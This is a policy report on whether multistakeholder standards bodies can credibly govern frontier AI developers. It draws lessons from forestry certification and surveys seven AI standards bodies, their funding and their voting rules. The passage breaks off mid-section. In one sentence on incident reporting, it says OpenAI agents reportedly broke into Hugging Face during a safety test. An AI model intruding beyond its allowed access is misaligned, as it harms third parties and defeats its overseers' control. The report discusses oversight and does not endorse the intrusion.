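# Can multistakeholder consortia set credible safety standards for frontier AI developers?

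## What a multistakeholder standards body does and what makes its standards credible

A multistakeholder body is an organisation in which companies and civil society groups, sometimes with governments, jointly decide on a standard for how companies should behave. Since the early 1990s, such bodies have written standards for logging, garment factories, mines, palm oil and online privacy. Companies join voluntarily, and in most of these bodies outside inspectors check whether members follow the rules. A newer question is whether this arrangement could work for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, or ones close to them, and whether outsiders would have good reason to trust the result.

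Frontier developers hold much of the knowledge needed to judge their safety. They build the models, run safety evaluations (tests of what a model can or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards hold), and see the results first. Lawmakers have less to go on. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes their "evidence dilemma": rules that come too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. One response is California's frontier AI law, SB 53, under which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

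Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals in early December 2026, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The administration has acted without waiting for legislation. The paper treats its current approach as effectively a licensing regime, and the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information, so without a standard the auditors have nothing definite to check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to supply one through their own body, which they want to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to insiders cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic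 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### From the forest to the label

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is a membership organisation that sets standards for forestry. The first product certified under its rules was a wooden spatula, which went on sale in the United Kingdom in 1996 or 1997, according to FSC's timeline. If a shop sells such a spatula today, a chain of organisations is behind the logo on its handle. FSC's *Certification system* describes their jobs.

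FSC writes the *standard*, a set of requirements that an outsider can use to check conduct or a product. One FSC standard covers forest management. Another, the chain-of-custody standard, covers the sawmill, the carver and the importer, so that wood from a certified forest stays traceable on its way to the shop. FSC also sets rules for the inspectors, but it does not issue certificates.

That work falls to an *assessor*, any outside organisation that examines a company or, in the AI case, its models. In forestry, assessors are called certification bodies. Some are nonprofits, and others are large commercial firms in a fast-growing industry. Bartley, a sociologist who studies labour and environmental standards, notes that the testing companies SGS and Bureau Veritas have tripled in size as they expanded auditing worldwide. An auditor examines the forest operation and makes a recommendation,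 which a second expert who took no part in the audit reviews before the certification body decides. If the certification body approves, it issues a *certification*, a formal statement by an assessor that a company or product meets a standard. The forest company signs a trademark licence with FSC and may then use the logo. The assessor returns for further audits, and the forest management reports are public.

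Assessors can be lax, or too friendly with their clients, so another body approves them and can withdraw its approval. This is called *accreditation*. For FSC, a separate organisation, Assurance Services International, checks the certification bodies every year, partly in the field, and can suspend one that falls short. It has no contract with the forest companies and cannot suspend them. If it finds a problem in a forest, it has to raise this with the certification body and make sure that body acts.

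A *sanction* is a penalty a member faces for breaking the standard. Here the certification body can suspend or terminate the logger's certificate, and FSC can block the company from the system. The logger then loses the label and any customers who insist on it, but keeps the forest and the sawmill and can still sell the same wood without the label.

In *Timber certification and the pursuit of credible claims*, Cabarle and Ramos de Freitas, writing as FSC's chairman and treasurer in the 1990s, took a certifier's independence to mean that it shares neither equity nor governing bodies with the producer. This definition is weak because a certifier can meet it and still depend on fees from the companies it inspects for its income, as FSC's certifiers do.

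At least on paper, the same chain can apply to frontier AI. A standard might list the safety evaluations a developer must run before a release and the results that should stop it. An assessor with access to the model and internal records would check that the developer ran the evaluations and acted on the results, and an accreditor would check the assessor. Unlike a forest, though, a model may have been replaced by the next annual audit.

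### Who has a vote

Many organisations that publish industry standards are not multistakeholder bodies, and their names reveal little about whether they are. Who votes on the final text of a standard is a better guide.

*The New Regulators?* (2017), a report by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, applied this criterion strictly. Its database included an initiative only if the initiative's rules required more than one group (industry, civil society, government or affected communities) to sit on its main decision-making body. The initiative also had to set standards for its members, be voluntary, work in more than one country and deal with a matter of public concern. Forty-five initiatives met these criteria. FSC, whose members vote in economic, social and environmental chambers, is a clear case. Of the initiatives that disclosed their board members, 43% had governments on the board,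 which is why "sometimes with governments" belongs in the definition.

An *industry body* is an organisation that companies alone govern, even if it consults others. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's environmental programme, is a long-standing example. Such a body may hold hearings, appoint distinguished advisers, publish every comment it receives and adopt many outside suggestions, but the companies can reject any suggestion and nobody outside can stop them. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will be an industry body unless its founders give outsiders a vote.

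A *government-brokered pledge* needs no continuing organisation. Officials bring companies together, the parties agree a text, and each company decides whether to sign. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are a borderline case because a monarch and a foundation brokered them rather than a ministry, but companies also take part by signing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories to the ten principles, two months after King Charles III convened a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the principles.

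All of these arrangements can produce similarly worded documents, but they differ in whose agreement a company needs to weaken the text. In a body like FSC, it needs votes from environmental and social groups. In an industry body, it needs only the agreement of other companies, which may find the text just as inconvenient. Under a pledge, it can stop complying without anyone's agreement.

### Why these bodies appeared in the 1990s

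FSC grew out of a failure of government. In *Some notes on the early years of FSC*, Synnott (2005), FSC's first director, recalls working for decades as a forester in countries where officials could not or would not enforce forestry laws. He was discussing the problem with a senior official in La Paz in 1991 when a woman came in to ask about permits for exporting alligator skins, then under a strict hunting ban. The official told her it was quite impossible, then changed this to "difficult", and he and the woman arranged to meet the next day. A survey for the International Tropical Timber Organization, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 1989 that the area of tropical forest deliberately managed for sustained timber production was negligible on a world scale.

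Campaigners shifted their attention from governments to retailers. In 1987 the British branch of Friends of the Earth published a *Good Wood Guide* that named retailers, including Harrods and the do-it-yourself chain B&Q, as contributors to rainforest destruction and gave others a seal of approval. Many companies earned the seal merely by selling no tropical timber, although temperate forests could be badly managed too, and Friends of the Earth had no criteria for identifying sustainable sources. It dropped the seal in 1990. Synnott concludes that a single campaigning group could not reliably judge something as complicated as forest management, and that the job needed agreed criteria and several kinds of participant.

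The campaigners had also tried the official route. In November 1989 the British delegation proposed that the timber organisation study the labelling of timber from well-managed forests, an idea developed with Friends of the Earth. Malaysia strongly opposed the proposal, with support from Indonesia and Cameroon, and the British removed all mention of certification and labelling from the objectives. More studies followed, but they led to no decision. According to Synnott, people who wanted certification concluded that they would have to do it themselves.

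Some companies had reasons to join them. A 1991 survey by the conservation group WWF, which Cabarle and Ramos de Freitas cite, found over 600 claims of sustainability on wood products in British shops, but only three companies able and willing to substantiate theirs. B&Q took the labels off its timber until a single credible one existed, and in 1991 it joined WWF in paying for early work on an independent monitoring agency. The Rio Earth Summit of 1992 produced no agreement to stop deforestation, and FSC's founding assembly met in Toronto the following year. FSC's *Our History* presents the organization as an alternative to boycotts, which lowered the value of forest land and so gave owners less reason to keep it as forest.

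Other industries went through something similar. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that spent a decade studying these bodies, describes exposés in the 1990s and 2000s of abuses ranging from sweatshops to internet companies breaching their users' privacy for repressive governments. Neither the states where the harm occurred nor the companies' home states held the companies to account, so civil society groups and companies created voluntary frameworks instead. Mayer and Gereffi, in *Regulation and Economic Globalization*, call the result "private governance", in which non-governmental institutions take on work once left to governments. The founding of new bodies has since slowed, and more than 80% of the 45 bodies in the 2017 database dated from before 2010.

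As in forestry, the law on frontier AI is weak and companies want a standard they can point to. But foresters outside the timber trade could walk into a logging concession and see what was wrong, whereas much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them. The pace is also different. About seven years passed between the rebuff of 1989 and the spatula, and Synnott writes that some of FSC's own board members thought it had moved too fast when it signed its first accreditation contracts in 1996.

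### Four tests of credibility

Credible does not mean the same as good. The forestry claims that went unsubstantiated in 1991 may have included true ones, but a customer had no way to pick them out. In the same way a frontier developer might be scrupulously careful under a standard that deserves no trust. A standard is credible when a sceptical outsider, with no inside knowledge and no wish to be charitable, has grounds to believe four things:

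1. The companies under the standard do not control it.
2. The companies that matter follow it.
3. A certificate separates the compliant from the rest.
4. A breach costs more than it gains.

A standards body risks *capture*, which is control by the companies it exists to restrain. Capture can be open, as when an industry writes its own rules, or gradual, as when civil society members run short of money and stop attending. Outsiders can look for signs of capture in the body's voting rules, membership lists and accounts, though they cannot observe motives.

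The second concerns *uptake*, the share of relevant companies that join a regime and put its standard into practice. How much uptake is enough depends on the harm. If careful logging spreads to a third of the world's forests, very roughly a third of the damage stops, and the remaining loggers do not undo the gain. The most serious AI risks may not fall in proportion to uptake. If one model could help someone cause a disaster, getting four out of five developers to follow the standard provides much less than four-fifths of the protection.

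On the third, a certificate has to be hard to get without complying. Even then, it may not show that the regime changed anyone's behavior. A forest owner who already logs with care has the least to fear from an audit and is likely to join early. The buyer gets accurate information about that forest, but the regime has not changed how it is logged. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined and that observers can mistake for the regime's effect.

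The fourth can be written as a simple inequality. Let G be what a company gains from a breach, p the chance that the breach is discovered and sanctioned, and S the company's loss from the sanction. A purely self-interested company will comply if p × S is greater than G. If one breach in five is discovered and sanctioned, the loss must be more than five times the gain. For a developer racing a rival to release a model, G may be very large, and a reprimand will not outweigh it. Companies also care about their reputation and the views of their staff, so the formula underestimates some companies' willingness to comply, but a sceptic would still want p × S to exceed G.

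Tougher standards or sanctions can reduce uptake, because membership is voluntary and companies can leave. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reports that in the worst cases members have withdrawn instead of remedying abuses. A body can keep all its members by setting undemanding rules, but wide uptake of those rules has little value.

### Writing norms and holding companies to them

The timber chain involves both defining good conduct and making companies comply. FSC gives these jobs to separate organisations, and some bodies only define good conduct. Of the 45 bodies in the 2017 database, 41 evaluated whether members complied, 35 had the power to sanction a member that did not, and 15 published evaluation results for individual members. The figures come from the bodies' own websites and record whether a power existed, not whether anyone had used it, so they probably make the field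 look better than it is. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which cover the guards that oil and mining companies hire, relied on members' self-reports.

After reviewing 40 initiatives, MSI Integrity concluded that such bodies are suitable for creating norms, learning and building trust, but not for holding companies to account, which it thought required regulation. It was asking whether workers and communities had protection from abuse, not whether a company had tested a product properly, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to AI. The distinction between creating norms and holding companies to account does apply, and it is relevant to the developers' own plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents,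 and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remain undefined.

One body can write a standard while another enforces it. Two of the three federal proposals would rely on independent verification organisations to examine developers. Those organisations could in principle use a consortium's standard, while the government kept the power to block a release.

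## The bodies writing safety standards for frontier AI developers

At least seven bodies are writing, or preparing to write, safety standards that could apply to frontier developers. The same few companies are involved in most of them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, which announces one of the seven, lists eight other standards forums the company takes part in. A civil society group with two policy staff could not follow them all.

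### Three bodies that companies started

The Partnership on AI is the oldest of these bodies. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016 as a nonprofit to develop good practice in AI, and promised companies and outsiders equal representation on its board. The first outside directors, named in January 2017, included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation, as well as Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so he would count as a company representative today.

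Companies and philanthropic foundations fund the Partnership on AI. Civil society groups, universities and media organisations join its discussions, though at least one civil society partner has resigned, doubting that the talks changed what companies did. The Partnership's main publication for frontier developers is its 2023 guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. A developer selects the type of model and release and receives a list of recommended practices, which is longer for more capable models. Following the recommendations is voluntary, and the Partnership does not audit developers, issue certificates or penalise partners that disregard its advice.

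MLCommons publishes measurements instead of advice. It grew out of an effort by engineers to compare the speed of machine-learning hardware, and became a formal consortium in December 2020. Its founding board had members from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and one Harvard professor. Member companies pay dues. In December 2024, MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) that grades chatbots on how often they give hazardous answers. MLCommons controls the benchmark's name, so it can object if a company advertises a score obtained by breaking the rules. But it cannot make a company take the test, and a company with a poor grade can still release its model.

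The Frontier Model Forum is the only one of the three devoted to frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It describes itself as an industry-supported nonprofit with three jobs: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Outsiders have been advisers from the start. Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* reports that, at the launch, the founders planned to consult civil society and governments on the design and to appoint an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but would set up the charter, governance and funding themselves.

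The Forum's main leverage over a company is its membership condition, which requires a strong commitment to safety in developing frontier models and participation in joint projects. In principle, a company whose commitment lapsed could lose its place, but outsiders would find a "strong commitment" hard to check, even with the Forum's publications. Its technical report on frontier capability assessments covers tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, among other dangers. The Forum presents the report as a snapshot of current practices in a fast-moving science. The report can help a company set up its own tests, but it describes what companies already do and doesn't set requirements that an auditor could check them against.

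### The official routes

The US government has its own consortium, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. NIST launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including the leading developers, universities and civil society groups. Members sign a cooperative research agreement and contribute expertise, while NIST decides what to publish under its own name. For example, NIST sought public comment on its drafts on managing the misuse of powerful models, but neither commenters nor consortium members had a vote on the text. NIST can end its agreement with a member, but the member would lose only its place in the discussions.

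The consortium began under the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI also tests frontier models with their developers, and its future workload matters to the plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are drafting.

A more traditional route is through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit. ANSI accredits other organisations to write standards rather than writing them itself, provided they follow its rules on openness and consensus. One of these is the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), run by a technology trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join a new INCITS project,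 number 594202x. The project is to produce a framework covering every stage of managing the risks particular to frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Unlike a consultation, this invitation offers a vote. Each organisation that joins an INCITS committee and pays its annual fee normally gets one, so a civil society group could vote on the text on the same terms as Google. ANSI also requires a balance of interests, which usually means that no category should make up more than a third of the voters on a safety-related standard, or a majority on any other. But the usual categories are producers, users and general interest, and the users of frontier AI include banks, hospitals and software firms. A committee made up largely of companies that sell or buy AI could therefore meet the rule with very few public-interest members.

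Industry is already close to the project. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed it in ANSI's announcement and was due to moderate a session on it in July, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. This is sensible because the Forum's members know most about current testing. Practices first written down in an industry body could also become an American National Standard, which would give them the added authority of a process open to everyone. Such a standard would still be voluntary, and INCITS could not fine a company for ignoring it, though a law or a contract could require companies to follow it.

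OpenAI co-founded the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, and expects it to turn international standards and government frameworks into practical assessment criteria. These texts tend to be general. A framework may tell a developer to assess its risks, for example, without specifying what evidence would satisfy an assessor. OpenAI expects the criteria to come in separate modules that different organisations can combine. A hospital might buy an application from one company that runs on a second company's model in a third company's data centre. If assessors had checked each part against compatible criteria, the hospital could reuse their evidence.

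Audits need criteria of this kind, so Appia could become important even if few people outside the industry hear of it. Appia had not yet released its specifications when OpenAI announced its own role, and the announcement doesn't include voting rules or fees. In many Linux Foundation projects, the companies that pay the highest membership fee get seats on the governing board. If Appia follows that pattern, anyone may be able to read and use its specifications while companies keep control of the organisation.

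### A FINRA for frontier AI

The three companies' plan is more ambitious than any of these. It goes back to July 2026, when Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has to belong, and FINRA can fine or expel members.

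Under the proposal, the body would set benchmarks and a threshold above which a model counts as "frontier-class". A developer with such a model would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and could look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests, perhaps quarterly at first. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The developer would work with the body to fix any critical weakness found after release.

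Thirty days is a maximum under this wording, so a developer that handed over its model two days before launch would arguably have complied.

All this would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, Hassabis wanted passing them to become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States. Only a government could impose that requirement. A company that skipped the voluntary tests would give up some of the prestige that Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry. If it skipped the mandatory tests, it would lose the American market, which for most developers would outweigh the gain from an early release. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

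Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing power. The board was meant to offset this reliance on industry funding. In the essay, the board only has to include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an interview from the same day, describes a stronger version, with an independent majority of Turing Award winners and other credentialed experts alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world. Companies could find such a board hard to pressure, but it has no seat for a consumer group, a trade union or any other civil society organisation.

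### How the federal version stalled

The idea gained support for a few weeks. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman broadly agreed on outside testing before release, and on a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about who should hold these powers, with Amodei favouring a government agency that could block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. By 21 July, the proposal was gaining momentum, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), though Kahn also asked in the headline whether it was any good.

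The account of what happened next comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. According to 李's detailed retelling in Chinese, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House considered a public-private regulator and went as far as drafting an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan, summarising the same report, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right, since Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government intervened further.

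The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord built around internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as self-regulatory.

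OpenAI has confirmed in a statement that the project exists. Almost everything else, including the tentative name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI, comes from The Information's anonymous sources. The details below are a working group's plans as of late September, and the founders may have changed them since.

### What the authority would do

李 sets out the four tasks that those sources describe for the authority. It would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises, and run a scheme for approving independent audit firms and individual auditors.

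A recent case shows why incident reporting needs rules. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents reportedly broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. A reporting standard would have to specify whether an intrusion during a test counts as an incident, who must be told and how quickly.

The work on past promises has had less attention but could be useful sooner. Frontier developers have signed several vaguely worded pledges. Agreement on what each pledge requires would let auditors check whether developers had kept it, even before the authority had written its own standards.

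News reports describe the fourth task as certifying auditors, which this report calls accreditation. FSC leaves accreditation to a separate organisation, but the authority would both write the standard and accredit the auditors. Auditors who depend on it for accreditation would have a reason to be lenient with its founders, who would be among the companies they inspect. The founders could reduce this problem by handing accreditation to a separate organisation, or to a board they do not appoint. Given the White House's end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors, the first ones may well start work before there is anyone to accredit them.

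The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but part of the group thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests, and some members wanted evaluations in addition to CAISI's. Nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. If both tested the same model and reached different conclusions, a developer could cite the more favourable one unless there was a rule for which result took priority.

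Membership was also undecided. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The sources expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round, but the standards could cover them later if their models crossed the threshold. Hassabis had wanted the framework to be able to cover frontier-class models from any country, open or closed. Leaving Meta out at first might be technically correct, but it would also suit a body that needs to launch without opposition from Zuckerberg.

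Other companies fear being governed by the authority more than being left out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Some people in the industry similarly worry that the authority could become a barrier to entry and shut open-source developers out of the rule-making. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

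The plan's largest gap is enforcement. In July the three chief executives favoured a body able to limit access to dangerous systems, but none of the four tasks reported in September includes that power. A private authority could refuse or withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its membership agreement might allow it to expel a developer, but it could not keep a model off the market. Like FINRA, the body would be private and funded by industry, but it would lack federal oversight and compulsory membership, which are much of the reason brokerage firms take FINRA seriously.

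The names under discussion suggest that the founders want political weight. For posts such as chief executive and chair, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration. Barnes and Christiano have the right expertise, but like many people who understand frontier testing, they also have ties to organisations the authority would deal with.

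In early December the planned launch window was still open.

### Which of the seven are multistakeholder

| Body | Who decides | Who pays | Output | Power over a member | Multistakeholder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | A board of company and outside directors | Companies and foundations | Guidance on deploying foundation models | None beyond ending the partnership | Yes, but it writes advice |
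| MLCommons | Mostly companies, with some academics | Member companies | AILuminate benchmark | Can object to misuse of its scores | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Reports on current practice | Could in principle end membership | No, an industry body |
| NIST-led consortium | NIST | US government; members contribute expertise | Advice that feeds into NIST's work | Can end the member's agreement | No, government decides |
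| INCITS project 594202x | Committee members, normally one vote each | Fee-paying members | A framework, begun in June 2026 | None; the standard is voluntary | Possibly, if civil society joins |
| Appia Foundation | Not stated in OpenAI's announcement | Not stated in OpenAI's announcement | Planned assessment criteria | Not stated in OpenAI's announcement | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; board undecided (anonymous reports) | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal | None yet; four planned tasks (anonymous reports) | Undefined (anonymous reports) | No, on present plans |

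Only the Partnership on AI clearly gives civil society a share in decisions, and its guidance is too loose to count as a standard in the strict sense. MLCommons is harder to classify because it has an academic on its board, so companies do not quite govern it alone. But the academic does not represent a civil society group, and the founding board's make-up gave such groups no say.

The same distinction would apply to the new authority if its founders adopted the board Hassabis described. With a majority of independent experts, it would no longer be an industry body, but it would not be a multistakeholder body either, because the experts would use their own judgement and not answer to any organisation outside the industry. Much would depend on who could appoint and remove them.

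## Who controls the standard

A board can adopt the standard that companies want even when outsiders hold most of the seats. In their 2017 database, MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found that civil society was the largest group on 42% of the boards with known members, and industry on 37%. On three boards, industry had at least four representatives for each one from any other group, and no voting rules offset the imbalance. These boards belonged to a toy-factory scheme, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, and PEFC, a forest label that competes with FSC.

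Companies can also gain control by funding the standards body, setting its agenda, holding the technical knowledge, relying on voting rules that make change difficult, staying in the process longer than poorer participants can afford to, or threatening to leave. None of this requires bad faith, since a company may sincerely think a proposal needs another six months of discussion.

### Funding

Companies usually have more money than the groups that watch them, so standards bodies tend to depend on corporate money. At the Partnership on AI, companies make donations, while civil society groups pay no dues. The Partnership treats its main corporate gifts as general support, so a donor cannot tie the money to a particular project but can still give less the following year.

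Leibowicz (2025) asked some of the Partnership's participants about this in *Regulating Reality*, a study of synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI has generated or significantly altered). The study draws on 23 hour-long interviews. Thirteen interviewees came from institutions that had joined at least one of two Partnership projects. One project oversaw a Facebook competition for deepfake-detection software, and the other wrote a voluntary framework for companies that make or distribute synthetic media. Of these thirteen, seven worked in industry, three in the media and three in civil society. The other ten interviewees were North American and European policymakers who took no part in either project.

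One of the three civil society participants said the Partnership was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy". This person still thought it had just enough distance from its funders, because it would lose its identity if it did too much for industry. Interviewees also valued voluntary work because it is fast and can lay the groundwork for legislation, though many said it could not replace regulation.

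Leibowicz led both projects, works full time at the Partnership and knew many of the interviewees professionally, as the paper discloses. People who had given up on the Partnership were also unlikely to be in the sample. The praise for its independence is therefore somewhat less reliable than the criticism, which people were making to a Partnership employee. A participant from industry said that voluntary commitments were "not effective at motivating action of any kind".

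Unlike brokerage firms under FINRA, the AI companies paying for the planned Standards Authority could withhold their money if they disliked a rule. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the authority would have no government agency backing it.

### The agenda

A consortium can hold fair votes on every proposal it considers and still avoid contentious subjects. The digital rights group Access Now faced this problem at the Partnership on AI, which it joined in about 2019 and left in October 2020. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

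The Partnership on AI's members could hardly have agreed on a position on facial recognition. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020), members Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while three other members, the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported campaigns for bans. When a consortium takes no position on a product that is already on sale, companies can keep selling it.

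In its resignation letter, Access Now also complained that civil society's role was shrinking. It said it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. More than half of the members were by then nonprofit or civic organisations, so the problem was not their number. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had only been running programmes for two years. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake competition, and said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced other companies, but declined to name them.

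The resignation is only partial evidence of capture, because a group that wants a ban will be disappointed by any body that seeks common ground between campaigners and vendors. The complaint about company behaviour is harder to dismiss, and Lyons does not rebut it, because she does not name her examples. VentureBeat also reported that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders could not tell whose views had prevailed.

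Whoever writes the first draft also has an advantage, because everyone else must win support for each change. The EU dealt with this by appointing independent experts to draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Technical information

MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center observed that civil society representatives may lack the industry knowledge to participate fully in decisions. In a factory scheme, these representatives can ask workers whether the fire doors are locked, but few people outside an AI developer have seen its unreleased models.

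A board member might propose testing every major model update, with its safeguards removed, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A developer might object that the tests would take six weeks and reveal little that the previous round had not. This may be true, but the people best placed to check are at rival developers, which would face the same delay. Unless the body has its own technical staff, or can ask a government laboratory with access to the models, the other members have to trust the developer's claim or vote without knowing whether it is true.

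### Voting rules

Suppose a standards body has a board of 15, with five seats for companies and ten for everyone else. Changing the standard takes a two-thirds majority. A civil society member proposes that developers publish their safety test results, and all five companies vote against it.

| What the ten non-company members do | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten vote for the reform | 10 | 5 | 66.7% | Passes |
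| One is absent | 9 | 5 | 64.3% | Fails |
| The companies persuade one to vote against | 9 | 6 | 60.0% | Fails |

The companies hold a third of the seats, but they can block the reform if one other member is absent or votes with them. That member could be an academic whose laboratory relies on a developer's computing power, or an official whose minister has asked for neutrality. If each of the ten other members independently has a 95% chance of attending and voting for the reform, it passes about 60% of the time; at 90% each, it passes about 35% of the time. Under a simple majority of eight votes, the reform could lose two of these supporters and still pass.

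The calculations depend on companies voting together, which they may not do. One of Leibowicz's industry interviewees was surprised by how hard it was for companies to reach even minimal agreement. If one company backed the reform, the other side would need one fewer vote from its own members.

The two-thirds rule also restrains companies, which would need the votes of five of the ten outsiders to weaken the standard. It therefore protects whatever text the body already has. This is good for the public if the first standard is strict, but an unchanged standard for frontier AI may become weaker in practice as the models it covers grow more capable. MSI Integrity found the same bias towards the status quo in real bodies, where civil society groups generally need company support for major reforms. If a body requires full consensus, a single company can block a reform.

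FSC protects its non-company members differently. In its general assembly, the economic, social and environmental chambers each hold a third of the voting power, however many members they have. Under the rules that FSC (2025) set for its latest assembly, a motion must pass three tests:

1. Members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber take part in the vote.
2. A simple majority in each chamber votes in favour.
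3. Two-thirds of the voting power across all chambers is in favour.

Abstentions count towards the first test but not the other two.

Persuading one environmental group achieves little under this system. If 51% of the economic chamber supports a motion, it passes as long as support in the other two chambers averages 74.5%. But companies also get a veto that they lacked on the imaginary board. If half of the economic chamber votes against a motion, it fails even if the other two chambers support it unanimously. The environmental and social chambers can block changes in the same way, which makes FSC hard to take over but also hard to reform.

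Members can vote online, and one member can carry proxies for up to five organisations and any number of individuals, which helps groups that cannot afford to travel. Once the members pass a motion, neither the board nor the staff can alter it. Members set the order of policy motions through a survey that counts every member equally, without the chamber weights, so a chamber with many members has more say over the order of business than over the result of a vote. The order matters because any motion that the assembly does not reach lapses.

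At the 2025 assembly in Panama, members voted on 36 motions, and FSC (2025) names 16 that passed. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) shows that the agenda also included proposals for a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples and stronger oversight of auditors, but neither is among the 16.

### Delay

A company can pay someone to attend meetings for years and usually earns money from the existing arrangement in the meantime. A small charity may have to drop other work to attend. MSI Integrity warns that opponents of change can use a body's procedures to delay it, using up civil society's limited resources.

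The most thoroughly documented example in technology is Do Not Track, a signal from a web browser telling websites that the user did not want to be tracked. Starting in 2011, a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, tried to agree on how websites should respond to the signal. The group included privacy advocates, academics, browser makers and advertisers.

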